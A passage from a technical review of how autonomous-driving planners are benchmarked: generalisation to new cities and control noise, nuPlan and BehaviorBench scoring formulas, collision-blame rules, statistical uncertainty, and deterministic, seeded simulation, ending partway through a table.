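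The roads seem to matter at least as much. Driving among IDM cars with identical settings, PDM-Closed scored 95 in Las Vegas and 91 in Pittsburgh.

### Five cities without retraining

*Shift & Drift* tests a much bigger change. Its developers converted drone recordings from Sindelfingen, Stuttgart, Munich, Berlin and San Francisco into nuPlan's format, so that planners built on nuPlan's four cities can drive there without retraining. Drone footage also captures road users that a recording car would miss because they are hidden behind another vehicle. In a scene recorded from a car, a planner that leaves the recorded path may drive through a space that looks empty only because the car's view of it was blocked.

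The conversion works as follows:

1. The developers translate each site's map into nuPlan's format.
2. They cut the recordings into 18-second windows, each overlapping the next by six seconds.
3. They make a separate scene for every car in the window that exceeded 1 m/s and touched nothing. The first three seconds are history and the planner drives the remaining 15.
4. They replay the recorded driver in the simulator and discard scenes in which that driver crashes, leaves the road or makes too little progress. A person then checks the rest.

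This produced 1,182 scenes, with far more pedestrians and cyclists than nuPlan's. These are the scores with replayed traffic, with the overall score for IDM traffic in the last column:

| Planner | Val14 | All five cities | Sindelfingen (490 scenes) | Munich (205) | Stuttgart (206) | Berlin (101) | San Francisco (180) | All five, IDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | 96 | 91 | 88 | 90 | 97 | 85 | 94 | 72 |
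| PDM-Closed | 93 | 48 | 27 | 57 | 60 | 55 | 78 | 50 |
| PlanTF | 84 | 34 | 29 | 29 | 41 | 44 | 40 | 49 |
| PLUTO | 93 | 37 | 12 | 46 | 55 | 62 | 60 | 63 |
| Diffusion Planner | 90 | 37 | 49 | 22 | 32 | 27 | 37 | 49 |
| CaRL | 94 | 73 | 74 | 58 | 73 | 73 | 86 | 70 |

Four of the five planners lost at least 45 points, and CaRL lost 21. Planners that scored almost the same on Val14 have very different scores here.

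CaRL leads because it makes more progress, not because it is safer. With replayed traffic, CaRL and PDM-Closed both avoided at-fault collisions in 89% of scenes, and with IDM traffic PDM-Closed avoided them more often, in 90% of scenes against CaRL's 84%. But a planner scores zero for a scene if it covers less than a fifth of the human driver's distance, and with replayed traffic this happened to PDM-Closed in a third of scenes and to CaRL in only 9%. In one example, CaRL used the opposite lane to pass parked vehicles that most planners got stuck behind.

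The overall ranking depends partly on how many scenes each city contributed. Sindelfingen, which has 41% of them, was PLUTO's worst city and Diffusion Planner's best. The two planners are nearly tied overall, but if each city counts equally, PLUTO scores 47 and Diffusion Planner 33. The scenes are not independent, because the windows overlap and one window can supply several cars. The 1,182 scenes also cover only five locations, so one awkward junction could lower a planner's score in many scenes.

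German driving habits are unlikely to be the only cause of the drop, because PlanTF and Diffusion Planner also lost more than half their Val14 score in San Francisco, although they had trained mainly on American cities. The new scenes differ from nuPlan's in road layout, number of pedestrians and how they were recorded, as well as in driving style. *Shift & Drift* leaves separating these causes to future work.

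The benchmark also needed looser scoring. Under nuPlan's usual thresholds, the recorded human drivers' score fell from about 90 to 65, mostly because of violations in scenes where the driving had been safe. The new thresholds halve the required time to collision to 0.5 seconds and let a car stray 3 m outside the drivable area instead of 0.3 m. This is reasonable for shared streets, but 3 m is wider than a car, so the benchmark probably misses some cases where a car really leaves the road.

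### Pushing the ego vehicle off course

A planner can also reach an unfamiliar state in an ordinary scene. Dauner and colleagues show an example in which PDM-Open extrapolates its own small errors after half a second of driving and eventually leaves the road. Cheng and colleagues found a similar problem when they gave imitation planners the ego vehicle's past motion as an input. These planners scored between 57 and 61 on Test14-random with replayed traffic, while a planner that received only the current position and heading scored 86. This is probably because a network can imitate human drivers quite well by continuing the car's past motion, which in closed loop includes the planner's own mistakes.

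Perfect imitation doesn't fully solve this. When Cheng and colleagues fed the human driver's exact trajectory to nuPlan's standard controller, the car scored 86 on Test14-hard, compared with 92 when it followed the trajectory perfectly. Small tracking errors account for the whole difference.

The second track of *Shift & Drift* creates such errors on purpose by adding noise to the ego vehicle's acceleration and steering commands. One type, jitter, is a new random error at every time step. The other, drift, changes gradually, so that a push to the left tends to last for about half a second. It follows the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process

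$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \theta x_k\,\Delta t + \sigma\sqrt{\Delta t}\,\varepsilon_k, \qquad \theta = 2\ \text{s}^{-1}$$

where *x* is the error added to the command, Δ*t* is the length of a time step and ε is a fresh random number at each one. The second term pulls the error back towards zero and the third keeps disturbing it. In the long run the typical size of *x* is σ/√(2θ), or σ/2. The benchmark uses the same σ values for both types, so at any given moment the drifting error is typically half as large as the jitter. It does more damage because it keeps pushing in one direction.

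These are the scores with replayed traffic at the highest noise level, where σ is 1.5 m/s² for acceleration and 0.3 radians (17 degrees) per second for steering. Each is an average over three random seeds.

| Planner | Val14, no noise | Val14, jitter | Val14, drift | Five cities, no noise | Five cities, jitter | Five cities, drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 93 | 76 | 70 | 48 | 41 | 41 |
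| PlanTF | 84 | 52 | 43 | 34 | 29 | 23 |
| PLUTO | 93 | 68 | 63 | 37 | 31 | 30 |
| Diffusion Planner | 90 | 63 | 53 | 37 | 33 | 30 |
| CaRL | 94 | 88 | 87 | 73 | 70 | 69 |

Every planner stayed within three points of its noise-free Val14 score at the lowest level of jitter, so the large differences appear only under quite severe disturbance. The developers describe the noise as a standard stress test, not a model of real hardware.

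They also write that noise compounds the difficulty of the new cities. The scores don't support this, since noise lowered every planner's score by less there than on Val14, both in points and in proportion. Drift halved PlanTF's score on Val14 but cut it by only a third in the new cities. A planner that already scores zero in many scenes has fewer points to lose, and the 3 m tolerance allows some drift off the road.

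PlanTF's score fell the most, even though it had been trained to recover. Cheng and colleagues had randomly displaced the ego vehicle in half of the training examples and taught the planner to return to the human driver's path. In an earlier version of the network, this raised the score on Test14-random from 72 to 86 when they also re-centred the scene on the displaced car, but only to 74 when they didn't. However, a single displacement at the start of an example is different from a push that continues while the car is trying to recover.

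*Shift & Drift* attributes CaRL's robustness to the random exploration in reinforcement learning, which forces a policy to practise recovering from its own odd actions. That is plausible, but CaRL also sets the controls directly, whereas the other planners output a trajectory that a separate controller follows. Testing a policy that is trained the same way but outputs trajectories would show how much of the advantage comes from the training.

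## Turning runs into scores

CaRL led in the five new cities by making more progress, so its lead depends on how much a benchmark rewards progress. The BARK experiments of 2020 avoided weighting progress by counting successes, collisions and timeouts separately. Cornelisse and colleagues give each drive a single mark, 1 if the car reaches its goal without colliding or leaving the road and 0 otherwise. Both methods count a smooth merge and a violent one the same. Most benchmarks therefore add marks for driving quality, and their designers have to decide how heavily to penalise a near miss compared with lost progress.

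### nuPlan's closed-loop score

nuPlan gives each scenario a score between 0 and 1 and averages the scores. Dauner and colleagues write the closed-loop score as a product, in which serious failures act as multipliers on a weighted average of four measures:

$$\text{score} = M \times \frac{5\,S_{\text{TTC}} + 5\,S_{\text{progress}} + 4\,S_{\text{speed}} + 2\,S_{\text{comfort}}}{16}$$

The multiplier *M* is 1 for a drive without serious failures. According to nuPlan's documentation, these failures reduce it:

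| Failure | *M* becomes 0 | *M* becomes ½ |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collision | with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, or with several objects | with one object, such as a traffic cone |
| Leaving the drivable area | by more than 0.3 m | – |
| Driving against the traffic | by more than 6 m in one second | by more than 2 m |
| Too little progress | less than 20% of the human driver's | – |

The four weighted measures work as follows:

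- Time to collision (TTC) earns 1 if it stays above 0.95 seconds throughout the drive, and 0 otherwise.
- Progress is the distance covered along the human driver's route, as a share of what the human covered, up to 1.
- The speed-limit mark falls from 1 as the planner speeds by more or for longer.
- Comfort earns 1 if acceleration, turning and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within set limits throughout, and 0 otherwise.

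Suppose the ego vehicle has to merge, and the human driver covered 100 m in the recorded scene. A timid planner drives 30 m and waits smoothly at the end of its lane. It loses marks only for progress, so it scores (5 + 1.5 + 4 + 2)/16 = 0.78. An assertive planner merges and covers the full 100 m, but it comes within 0.9 seconds of a collision and brakes at 4.5 m/s², just over the comfort limit of 4.05. It scores (0 + 5 + 4 + 0)/16 = 0.56, less than the planner that never merged. If the timid planner had stopped after 19 m, it would have scored zero.

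A planner can't realistically get a perfect score either. Dauner and colleagues point out that the human drivers often broke the speed limit, so a planner that obeys it falls behind on progress. nuPlan's software records how much speed the car loses in each at-fault collision, but this doesn't affect the score, so a gentle bump into another car lowers the score as much as a high-speed crash.

### BehaviorBench's score

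In BehaviorBench, the timid planner would get nothing, since it misses its goal. Distelzweig and colleagues calculate the score as

$$\text{score} = (1 - C)(1 - O)\,G\,\left(0.2\,S_{\text{comfort}} + 0.5\,S_{\text{alignment}} + 0.3\,S_{\text{centre}}\right)$$

*C* is 1 if the ego vehicle caused a collision, *O* is 1 if it left the road, and *G* is 1 if it came within 2 m of its goal at a low enough speed. Otherwise each is 0.

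Suppose a merge lasts eight seconds, or 80 time steps. At each step, the car can break up to three comfort limits, for forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and jerk. If it breaks 24 of the possible 240, the comfort mark is 0.9. The alignment mark is the share of steps in which the car points within 15 degrees of its lane's direction, so 72 of 80 steps gives 0.9. The centre mark falls from 1 to 0 as the average distance from the nearest centreline grows from 0 to 2 m, so an average of 0.5 m gives 0.75. The drive's score is the weighted sum 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.855.

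A planner that follows its old lane perfectly and never merges would earn 1 on all three marks, but its score would be 0 because *G* is 0. If the merging car had clipped another car just before the goal, its score would also have dropped from 0.855 to 0.

The average score over all scenes combines how often a planner succeeds with how well it drives when it does. On Interactive1k with IDM traffic, the self-play planner's average of 45.1 and goal rate of about 80% imply that its successful runs scored only about 56 out of 100 on average. PDM-Closed succeeded much less often, but by the same calculation its successful runs scored close to 100.

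### Who caused the collision

Both formulas penalise only collisions the ego vehicle caused. Dauner and colleagues explain that nuPlan does so because most other road users don't react.

If the ego vehicle is halfway through the merge when its side hits a car already in the next lane, both benchmarks count the collision as its fault because it was changing lanes. If it has finished merging, brakes sharply for no reason and is hit from behind, neither benchmark counts the collision as its fault, although a human witness might.

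The rules differ when the ego vehicle cuts in too closely and is hit from behind while still changing lanes. nuPlan treats this as a rear-end collision and doesn't blame the ego vehicle, but BehaviorBench blames it. A planner that forces its way into small gaps can therefore look safer under nuPlan's rule. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) uses a different rule, which also blames a moving ego vehicle for touching a pedestrian or cyclist with its side, and for any rear contact while it is reversing.

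The rule for which collisions count can change which planner looks safest. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao et al., 2026) tested four planners on 55 recorded scenes, using a simulator that renders camera images and laser scans from real recordings. With replayed traffic, GaussianFusion had the fewest episodes with an at-fault collision (24) but the most with a collision that wasn't its fault (58). VAD had 35 of each, which was the most at-fault episodes and the fewest of the other kind. The two counts therefore rank these planners in opposite orders, and they shouldn't be added together because an episode can appear in both.

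Most of the collisions that the rule excuses seem to be artefacts of replay. In Li and colleagues' test, 98% of them were rear-end collisions, and only 6% followed hard braking by the ego vehicle. When the other cars could brake for the ego vehicle, the number of episodes with excused collisions fell from 195 to 9 out of 656, while the number with at-fault collisions did not change significantly.

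A score that excuses every rear-end collision can favour a planner that brakes abruptly. Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026), in *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, added a rule-based emergency brake to a learned planner and tested it on 150 scenes. Scenes with an at-fault collision fell from 34 to 11, averaged over two runs, and the mean score rose from 0.52 to 0.60. But scenes in which another car hit the ego vehicle from behind rose from 15 to 24. The score doesn't directly penalise those extra collisions, though Hiratsuka and colleagues acknowledge that such braking would be hazardous on the road. Testers should publish counts of both at-fault and rear-end collisions.

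### Equal averages, opposite failures

Even with a perfect rule for blame, planners that fail in different ways can have the same average score. Suppose two planners each face 100 merges in nuPlan. One never merges and scores 0.78 every time, as in the earlier example. The other merges well in 80 scenes, scoring 0.975 in each, and causes a crash in the other 20, scoring 0. Both average 0.78. In BehaviorBench, the planner that never merges would score 0, and the one that crashes in a fifth of its merges would score far higher.

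The driving score in CARLA has a similar weakness. It multiplies the share of the route that a planner completes by a penalty for collisions and broken traffic rules, so a planner can lose marks for a collision and win some back by driving on. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, measured this with what they call failure-boundary profiles. In one of their tests, two parked cars leave a corridor between them. The method works as follows:

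1. The testers change one factor and keep the rest of the scene fixed. Here, the corridor narrows in 12 steps from 3.64 m to completely closed.
2. They measure every variant and label it passable or blocked. The car is 1.84 m wide, and with room for mirrors and a safety margin it needs 2.30 m, so the four narrowest corridors count as blocked.
3. Each planner drives every variant three times, with different random traffic.
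4. For each run, the testers record whether the planner tried to get through and whether it did so without touching anything. The share of runs with an attempt is the planner's commitment, and the share of clean passes is its competence.
5. They fit an S-shaped curve to each set of shares and read off the width *x*\* at which it crosses one half:

$$P(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (x - x^*)}}$$

Here *x* is the corridor width and β sets how steep the curve is. If a planner fails every run at one width and passes every run at the next, there is no gradual change to fit, so the testers use the midpoint of the two widths as the boundary. A rule-based reference planner, which is given the exact positions of objects, refused every corridor up to 3.02 m and passed every one from 3.26 m, so its boundary is 3.14 m.

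These are the results for six of the seven planners. The last two columns cover the 12 runs at blocked widths.

| Planner | Commitment boundary (m) | Competence boundary (m) | Stopped | Mean driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based reference | 3.14 | 3.14 | 12 | 37.8 |
| TFv6 | 2.82 | 2.84 | 12 | 39.1 |
| TF++ | 2.67 | 2.79 | 12 | 40.6 |
| HiP-AD | 2.19 | 2.51 | 11 | 39.2 |
| BridgeDrive | always attempts | 2.90 | 0 | 36.1 |
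| SimLingo | always attempts | 3.38 | 0 | 52.2 |

The narrowest corridor TFv6 attempts is almost the same width as the narrowest it can pass. SimLingo attempts every corridor, even the closed one, but needs 3.38 m to pass cleanly. On the blocked widths, SimLingo still scored higher than the planners that stopped, but BridgeDrive, which also pushed through, scored lowest.

Bulat and colleagues also combine the labels into a decision accuracy, which gives equal weight to going when the way is clear and stopping when it isn't:

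$$\text{DA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of clean passes on passable variants} + \text{share of stops on blocked variants}\right)$$

They averaged this over the corridor test and two tests of a left turn across oncoming cars, with gaps of varying size. BridgeDrive had a mean driving score of 71.8, the fourth highest, but a decision accuracy of 0.26, the lowest of any driving planner. A planner that never moved would have had a decision accuracy of 0.50. BridgeDrive never stopped at a blocked corridor, waited at only 3 of 29 gaps that were too short, and passed cleanly in only 21 of the 40 runs where it should have gone.

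Decision accuracy is also an average, so it can hide the same kind of differences. A planner that never moves scores 0.50, and so did one version of the planner PlanT 2.0, which always went and always passed cleanly when the way was clear. The two curves distinguish them. The labels also depend on judgement, particularly in the left turns, where a gap counts as usable only if it leaves half a second to spare. When Bulat and colleagues varied that margin from 0 to 1 second, the top two and bottom two planners kept their places, but those in the middle changed order. The summary also rests on only three tests.

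The left turns come closest of these tests to measuring how well a planner judges other drivers, and the learned planners did badly on them. TFv6 waited at 6 of the 29 short gaps and the reference planner at 13. Of the other learned planners, only BridgeDrive waited at any. The same two curves would suit the BARK lane change, with the drivers' time gap as the variable, because some planners there failed by waiting and others by crashing.

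### How much of a score is chance

Any score also depends on which scenes the tester happened to use. If a planner collides in a share *p* of *n* independent scenarios, the usual 95% interval for its true collision rate is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A tester who repeated the whole procedure many times with fresh scenarios would find that about 95% of such intervals contained the true rate. With the BARK lane change's 600 scenarios per setting, a planner that collides in 5% of them has an interval of 5 ± 1.7 points, or 3.3 to 6.7%. The same planner's interval on other splits would be:

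| Split | Scenarios | Interval around 5% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| interPlan | 80 | ± 4.8 |
| Test14-hard | 280 | ± 2.6 |
| BARK lane change | 600 | ± 1.7 |
| Interactive1k | 1,000 | ± 1.4 |

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes four times as many scenarios. The difference between two planners' collision rates is less certain than either rate alone. If each planner runs on a separate set of 600 scenarios and collides in about 5% of them, the confidence interval for the difference is about ± 2.5 percentage points. Running both planners on the same scenarios can narrow it.

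The formula fails when there are no collisions, because it gives an interval of zero width. A planner that completes 100 scenarios without a collision could still have a true collision rate of up to about 3%, since a planner with that rate would avoid collisions in all 100 about one time in twenty. This applies to the BARK planner that knew the drivers' true models and never collided in 100 scenarios per setting.

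Average scores have intervals too. For scores from 0 to 1 with an average of *m*, the spread is largest when every scene scores either 0 or 1, so the collision formula with *m* in place of *p* gives an upper limit on the interval. On Val14, with 1,118 scenarios and an average of 92, this limit is ± 1.6 points. CaRL's one-point lead over PDM-Closed among SMART cars is therefore weak evidence that it would also lead on a new set of scenes.

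Averages over small splits are far less certain. The lane-change test by Hagedorn and colleagues, for example, has ten scenes per density level. If six scenes scored 100 and four scored 0, the average would be 60, with an interval of about ± 30. PDM-Closed's fall from 62 to 46 at high density could easily look different in ten other scenes. GC-PGP's fall from 61 to 0 is harder to explain by the choice of scenes.

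A bootstrap gives an interval without assuming how the scores are distributed. The tester draws scenes at random from the tested set, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original, then averages their scores. After thousands of such draws, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. Hiratsuka and colleagues did this for their 150 scenes and found that the emergency brake raised the mean score by 0.082, with an interval from 0.023 to 0.143. They had tuned the brake's thresholds on the same 150 scenes, and the interval doesn't account for the error this introduces.

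Both methods also assume that the scenarios are independent. Li and colleagues' 656 episodes came from only 55 scenes, and episodes on the same road with the same surrounding cars tend to have similar results. Resampling whole scenes, with all their episodes, gives a more realistic interval than resampling individual episodes.

### Training the planner again

Testing on more scenarios doesn't remove the variation that comes from training. A learned planner starts from random network weights and gathers partly random experience, so training it twice with different random seeds produces networks that drive differently. An interval over scenarios shows how well the result for one trained network would hold on other scenes. Checking whether the training method would give a similar result again requires repeating the training with different seeds.

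Distelzweig and colleagues trained their self-play planner three times, and its scores on Interactive1k with replayed traffic had a standard deviation of 3.1 points. SMART's 1.2-point lead there is therefore too small to show which is better. In cautious traffic, the hybrid scored one point below the self-play planner, which is also well within the variation between runs (4.7 points for the hybrid and 2.6 for the self-play planner). The hybrid's 15-point lead with replayed traffic is much more convincing.

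The two kinds of variation add up roughly as

$$\text{standard error} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{training}}^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{scenes}}^2}{n}}$$

where *k* is the number of training runs, *n* the number of scenes, and each σ the corresponding standard deviation. For the self-play planner among IDM cars, the standard deviation between training runs was 2.6 points, and the one between scenes can be at most about 50. With three runs and 1,000 scenes, the standard error is at most about 2.2 points, with similar contributions from both sources. Testing on 10,000 scenes would reduce it only to about 1.6, because the training part would stay the same.

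Many comparisons include only one trained network per method. Hagedorn and colleagues used released networks, which avoids errors from retraining but leaves unknown how much the results would change with another training run. Hiratsuka and colleagues trained their planner once with a new component and once without it, using the same random seed. The version with the component scored 0.038 higher, but the interval over scenes ran from −0.018 to 0.093, and a second pair of training runs might have given a different gap.

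Bulat and colleagues tested three trained versions of PlanT 2.0. The versions had similar driving scores of 72.6, 71.4 and 70.4, and their decision accuracies were 0.56, 0.50 and 0.47. At the blocked corridors, one version stopped in 3 of its 12 runs and the other two never stopped.

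## Why comparisons need deterministic simulation

The simulator can add randomness to a planner's score, as can the choice of scenes and random variation in training. If a planner drives the same merge twice and crashes only once, a single run can't show whether it is safer than another planner.

Deterministic simulation removes this source of chance. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues define a deterministic simulation in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) as one that always produces the same result from the same history of states and actions. The history includes actions because a planner that brakes earlier should change what happens next.

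Chance and colleagues distinguish the spread between repeated runs from accuracy, which is how close the average result comes to reality. A simulator can be perfectly repeatable and still be wrong. For example, a replayed car that runs into a slow ego vehicle will do so at the same instant in every rerun, so repeating the run ten times adds no evidence that a real driver would have failed to brake. Conversely, a simulator whose drivers react at random could match real traffic on average even if no two runs were the same.

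Small variations between runs may be harmless. In their tests, Chance and colleagues accepted differences of up to 1 cm in a road user's position. A tolerance of 1 m would have been too coarse to distinguish a collision from a near miss, and a much smaller one would have flagged rounding errors.

### Tracing a difference to its cause

Suppose two versions of a planner drive the same merge and only one crashes. In a deterministic simulator, the two runs are identical until the versions first act differently. If they first differ after 2.4 seconds, when one starts to move over, the crash follows from that decision and what came after it. A tester can also keep the planner fixed and change only its forecast, or only the traffic model. Hart and Knoll's method of copying the simulated world and altering one car in each copy also relies on determinism.

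Determinism also helps with debugging. A developer can rerun a crash with more detailed logging, stop just before the impact and look at what the planner was forecasting. The developer can then change the code and run the scene again. With uncontrolled randomness, the crash might fail to recur by luck, and the change would look like a fix. Other researchers can also check a published result scene by scene and look for the cause of any disagreement.

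A change to a planner can cause a crash in one scene and still be an improvement overall. For example, a planner changed to brake a tenth of a second earlier may reach the next junction behind a different car and crash there, but the earlier braking might prevent several crashes in other scenes. Judging the change therefore takes many scenes, and deterministic simulation makes each of them more informative.

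### Fourteen scenarios out of a thousand

Suppose planners A and B each drive the same 1,000 scenarios once. A collides in 50 and B in 40, and 38 of the collisions happen in the same scenarios. A tester who ignores the overlap and treats the results as two separate samples would divide the difference by its standard error:

$$z = \frac{0.050 - 0.040}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.050 \times 0.950}{1000} + \dfrac{0.040 \times 0.960}{1000}}} \approx 1.1$$

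Two equally safe planners would differ by this much or more about 28% of the time. By convention, a difference counts as more than noise only when *z* reaches about 2.

A paired comparison uses the overlap. The 38 scenarios in which both planners crash and the 948 in which neither does can't show which is safer. That leaves 14, of which A crashes in 12 and B in 2. If the planners were equally safe, each of the 14 would be like a coin toss. The sign test calculates the chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction:

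$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{14}{0} + \binom{14}{1} + \binom{14}{2}}{2^{14}} = \frac{2 \times 106}{16384} \approx 0.013$$

The same 2,000 runs now give fairly strong evidence that B is safer on scenarios of this kind. No statistical test is needed for these particular 1,000 scenarios, because in a deterministic simulator A will always collide in ten more of them than B.

Pairing helps because a scenario that is hard for one planner tends to be hard for the other. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, which is about simulating the spread of disease, use the general formula for the difference between two results *X* and *Y*:

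$$\text{var}(X - Y) = \text{var}(X) + \text{var}(Y) - 2\,\text{cov}(X, Y)$$

In the example, the variance of the difference per scenario is 0.0475 + 0.0384 − 2 × 0.036 = 0.0139. Without the covariance term, it is 0.0859, so an unpaired comparison would need about six times as many scenarios for the same precision.

Now suppose the simulator is random. In any rerun, one in five of each planner's collisions disappears, and the same number appear in scenarios that the planner had previously got through. To keep the example simple, the new collisions of A and B fall in different scenarios. The collision rates stay at 5% and 4%, but the overlap shrinks. These are the counts to expect:

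| Result | Deterministic simulator | Random rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Both planners collide | 38 | 24 |
| Only A collides | 12 | 26 |
| Only B collides | 2 | 16 |
| Neither collides | 948 | 934 |
| Sign test, *p* | 0.013 | 0.16 |

B is still safer than A by the same margin, but the evidence for this is now weak. The tester would need about three times as many scenarios to recover the lost precision. Also, only about ten of the 26 scenarios in which A alone collides belong to the original 12, so a developer looking for A's particular weakness would spend most of the time on scenarios that were there by chance.

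Bernhard and colleagues wrote that this research "must" use deterministic environments, which is slightly more than a comparison of averages needs. With enough runs, a random simulator will also show which planner collides less often. But it takes more computing, and researchers can't explain an individual crash by comparing two single runs.

Researchers also use pairing for learned planners. *TrajWAM* (2026) trains five variants of a driving model with the same two random seeds and runs them all on the same 120 routes. For each route, it averages the difference between two variants over the seeds. It then bootstraps over the routes, drawing the same routes for both variants. The resulting interval accounts for variation between routes but not between training runs, because the two seeds stay fixed.

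A paired comparison requires each planner's result for every scenario. In the BARK lane change, all the planners drove the same stored scenarios, but Bernhard and colleagues published only percentages and average numbers of steps, so readers can't count the scenarios in which two planners' results differed.

### How BARK makes runs repeatable

BARK's agents all plan from the same snapshot before any of them moves, so the order in which the program processes them doesn't affect the result. If cars planned and moved one at a time instead, the second car would see the first car's new position before planning. The outcome for two drivers heading for the same gap could then depend on which of them came first in the program's list.

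When all agents move simultaneously, the outcome also doesn't depend on the computer's timing. In some simulators, the planner and the traffic are separate programs that exchange messages. If the computer is busy and a message arrives 0.05 seconds late, a car travelling at 15 m/s moves 0.75 m during the delay. In BARK, the simulator waits until every agent has planned, so a slow computer makes the run take longer without changing the outcome.

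Bernhard and colleagues want experiments to be reproducible whatever frequency the simulation runs at, but the results must depend partly on the step length. BARK's IDM cars are simulated as if the vehicle ahead kept a constant speed during each step. If that vehicle is braking at 2 m/s², its assumed position is wrong by 4 cm after a step of 0.2 seconds and by 1 cm after a step of 0.1 seconds. Agents also replan twice as often with the shorter step. Any published description of a test should therefore include the step length.

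BARK's core runs in a single thread, so it does one calculation at a time in a fixed order. The order matters because computers round the results of sums. Adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gives a very slightly different answer depending on which two numbers the computer adds first. Chance and colleagues point out that this rounding is repeatable if the order stays the same, but parallel threads may finish in a different order each time. BARK instead gains speed by running many scenarios at once, which can finish in any order because they don't affect each other.

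BARK drew the random starting positions and speeds for the lane-change experiment in advance and saved the complete set of scenarios in a file. Bernhard and colleagues warn that random number generators differ between systems, so the same seed, the number from which a generator starts, may produce different scenarios on another computer. Even simulators designed to be reproducible can differ between platforms. For example, the traffic simulator SUMO's documentation page *Randomness* lists a car-following model that behaves differently because platforms calculate logarithms differently.

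A planner can still behave differently between runs in a repeatable simulator. BARK's search planner tries random actions when exploring a plan, and the SAC policy samples its actions from a probability distribution. To repeat a run, the tester also has to fix the planner's seed or make the policy take its most probable action.

A search planner that stops after a set time is also a problem because it completes fewer iterations on a busy computer. Bernhard and colleagues avoided this by fixing the number of iterations, but their results don't show whether the planner could have finished in time on a real car. Finishing in time mattered a great deal when Tran and colleagues ran planners in real time.

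### One run, one future

The main objection to deterministic simulation is that real traffic is random. Two drivers in the same position may react differently, and so may one driver on different days. A deterministic benchmark simulates only one possible future for each scene, and repeating the run gives no further information. A planner that pulls into a gap and relies on the other driver to brake may pass every time, even though a real driver would sometimes not brake.

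When Hagedorn and colleagues put SMART into nuPlan, they made the simulator always take SMART's most probable movement "to make the simulation deterministic", so the less likely reactions never occur.

Taking the most probable movement at each step can produce an atypical driver. Suppose a driver next to the merging car has a 70% chance of holding its speed in each half-second step and a 30% chance of easing off to make room. The simulated driver will never ease off, so the planner will face an unusually stubborn driver in every run. If the simulator instead drew each step at random with the same probabilities, only 0.7⁶, or 12%, of drivers would hold their speed for three seconds. If the two probabilities were swapped, taking the most probable movement would produce a driver that always gives way at once, and it would look safe for the planner to force its way in.

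Variety also seems to matter for realism, since the Wayformer predictor scored higher as a traffic model when its trajectories were sampled than when its most probable trajectory was repeated.

Deterministic traffic can still contain varied driving. *nuPlan-R* calculates how varied the cars' paths are, based on their end points, lengths and curvature. Recorded traffic scores 0.988, the benchmark's own learned traffic 0.987 and IDM traffic 0.841. IDM cars follow a fixed formula, but determinism doesn't explain their low score, because replayed recordings are just as deterministic and score highest. IDM traffic scores low because its rules are simple. The measure covers variety among cars, whereas determinism removes variety between repeated runs of the same scene.

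### Random traffic that a tester can repeat

A simulator can have random drivers and still be deterministic. Computers normally produce "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. SUMO's drivers, for example, vary their speed at random by default, but two runs with the same settings produce the same results because the generator starts from the seed 23423 unless the user chooses another.

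A tester can therefore run every planner on each scene with the same set of, say, ten seeds. Each seed produces a different but repeatable future, so if a planner crashes with seed 7, the developer can replay that run. SUMO includes a tool for repeating a simulation with many seeds. Hagedorn and colleagues write that their version of SMART already supports non-deterministic behaviour, and they name testing with it as a next step.

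Seeds control only the randomness that a programmer put in on purpose. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, distinguish intentional from unintentional nondeterminism. An example of the intentional kind is a programmer who does not know why a pedestrian steps out and so may let the simulated pedestrian choose at random among observed behaviours. Unintentional nondeterminism comes from sources such as software bugs or a graphics engine whose timing varies, and it remains when the tester fixes the seed.

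A tester can check whether a simulator is deterministic by running the same scene several times with the same seed. Osikowicz and colleagues did this with 200 scenes in MetaDrive, a lightweight simulator, running each one ten times. All ten runs of a scene gave the same result and identical vehicle paths. Comparing the paths is the stricter check, since two runs can differ and still both end without a crash. The researchers had to reset the simulator explicitly before each scene, because it did not start up properly when they ran several in a row. They recommend checking at least 30 scenes ten times each before the main experiment, which takes 25 hours if a scene lasts five minutes.

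### Keeping the random numbers aligned

Using the same seed for two planners does not guarantee that they face the same random events because, as Klein and colleagues explain, most simulations of this kind take all their random numbers from one generator. If planner A's run needs a random number for an extra car that never appears in planner B's run, every later number in A's run is used for a different purpose than in B's. The drivers' reactions then no longer match, and most of the benefit of pairing the runs disappears.

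Their remedy is to give each type of decision its own random number generator, whose state depends only on the seed and the time step. Each simulated individual also has a fixed position in the list of numbers the generator produces. In a driving simulator, the driver behind the gap would then draw the same number at the same moment in both runs.

Suppose the number drawn is 0.42 and the driver yields if their probability of yielding is above that. Planner A edges over gently, which makes the probability 0.5, so the driver yields. Planner B cuts in sharply, which makes it 0.3, so the driver doesn't. Because both planners face the same draw, the difference comes from how they drove.

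In some of Klein and colleagues' disease simulations, this method reduced the number of runs needed for a given precision more than tenfold. The gain for driving could well be smaller, because once two planners act differently, the cars around the ego vehicle soon face different situations. SUMO partly supports this method by using separate random number generators for loading vehicles, for random traffic flows, for how vehicles drive and for the devices on them, so that adding a vehicle doesn't change how earlier ones behave.

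### How many seeds to run

Ten seeds per scene means ten times as many runs. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the tester wants to know. Suppose that one scene in ten is risky, and that a planner crashes in half of its runs there and never anywhere else. Its true collision rate is 5%. With *n* scenes and *m* seeds for each, the standard error of the measured rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{between}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{within}}^2}{n\,m}}$$

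The variance between scenes is 0.0225 here, and the average variance between runs of the same scene is 0.025. That gives these 95% intervals:

| Scenes | Seeds per scene | Total runs | Interval around 5% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | ± 1.4 |
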